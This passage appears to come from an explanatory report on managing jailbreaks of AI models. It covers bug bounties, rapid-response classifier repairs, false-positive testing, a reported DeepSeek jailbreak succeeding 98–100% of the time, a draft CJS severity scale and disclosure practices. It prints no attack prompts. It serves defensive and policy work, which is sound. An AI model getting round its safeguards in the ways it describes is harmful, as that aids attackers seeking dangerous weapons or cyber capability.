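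Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, find techniques that monitoring may miss. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, but doesn't pay for these. A successful bounty report is usually easier to act on than a suspicious conversation in a log, because the finder can explain which parts of the technique matter.

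Blocking the exact prompt is rarely enough, since the attacker can change a few words. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) studied how to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. Its method uses a language model to generate many variations on the observed attack, then fine-tunes an input classifier on them. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 on attacks similar to those observed and more than 15 on less similar variants. A repair is strongest against attacks close to the example that prompted it, so the original defence still has to handle attacks nobody has reported.

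The bank could use the same approach on its own guard. If the guard is a model that applies a written policy, the bank can add a description of the technique to the policy within hours and fine-tune the guard later. It can't repair the hosted model, so it also needs to tell the provider.

A repair can easily create new false alarms, because the harmful examples share a style with harmless requests. Anthropic's repair after the withdrawal of Fable 5 blocked the reported technique but interrupted ordinary coding more often. Before release, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same harmless requests, including plenty that resemble the attack. Rare errors require a large sample. If the false positive rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, a test with 10,000 requests would produce about five flags before and ten after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 requests,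 the numbers would be about 50 and 100, and the increase would be clear. Looking only at requests whose verdict changed makes the comparison more sensitive.

The operator should keep every known attack in a second test set and run it on each new model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across the dangerous domains it tested. The developer could have caught this failure with a test that takes minutes to run.

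### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An operator with several open reports has to decide which to repair first, and how urgently. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
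|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take an attacker further beyond existing tools, and help experts as well as novices |
| Breadth | The technique works on more kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

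Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that when the flaw became public in December 2021, no other tool or model could have found it, so the jailbreak would have received a more serious rating then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak scores CJS-0, although the model does exactly the same thing in both cases.

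This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a rating can fall as other tools catch up, or rise if the same jailbreak also works on a more capable model. An operator should therefore date each score and repeat the assessment after an upgrade. Adding the axes together can also understate the danger of a jailbreak that is secret and hard to use, because it scores low on two of them even if it would let a capable group do enormous damage. The assessor can raise the final level to correct for this, but doesn't have to.

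Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the systems security teams have used for two decades to score software flaws, the best known being CVSS. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes, so the industry may be settling on a common approach. A shared scale would help a government and a developer argue about the same thing, which they largely failed to do over Fable 5.

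### Who hears about a bypass

A rating is useful only if the report reaches someone who can act on it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that reports often don't. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

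Google has said that such programmes are the wrong solution because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The results on rapid response support this for familiar techniques. Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses that come from how the model was trained. In either case, researchers cannot use a button for rating one answer to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests.

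The weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements that cover all their findings. Anthropic's forbids them to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Secrecy before a repair is reasonable, since publication could help attackers. But a permanent ban keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail, and may prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

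Developers also grade most reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and a serious rating embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and an independent appeal. They would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a reasonable period has passed. They also propose an outside body to receive reports, assess them and alert every affected developer at once. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

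Both writers find jailbreaks for a living, or used to, and would benefit from better terms. Their case doesn't depend on that, because a developer can't repair a bypass it never hears about. An outside body, however, would be an attractive target because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, and its reports would lead to repairs only if developers cooperated.
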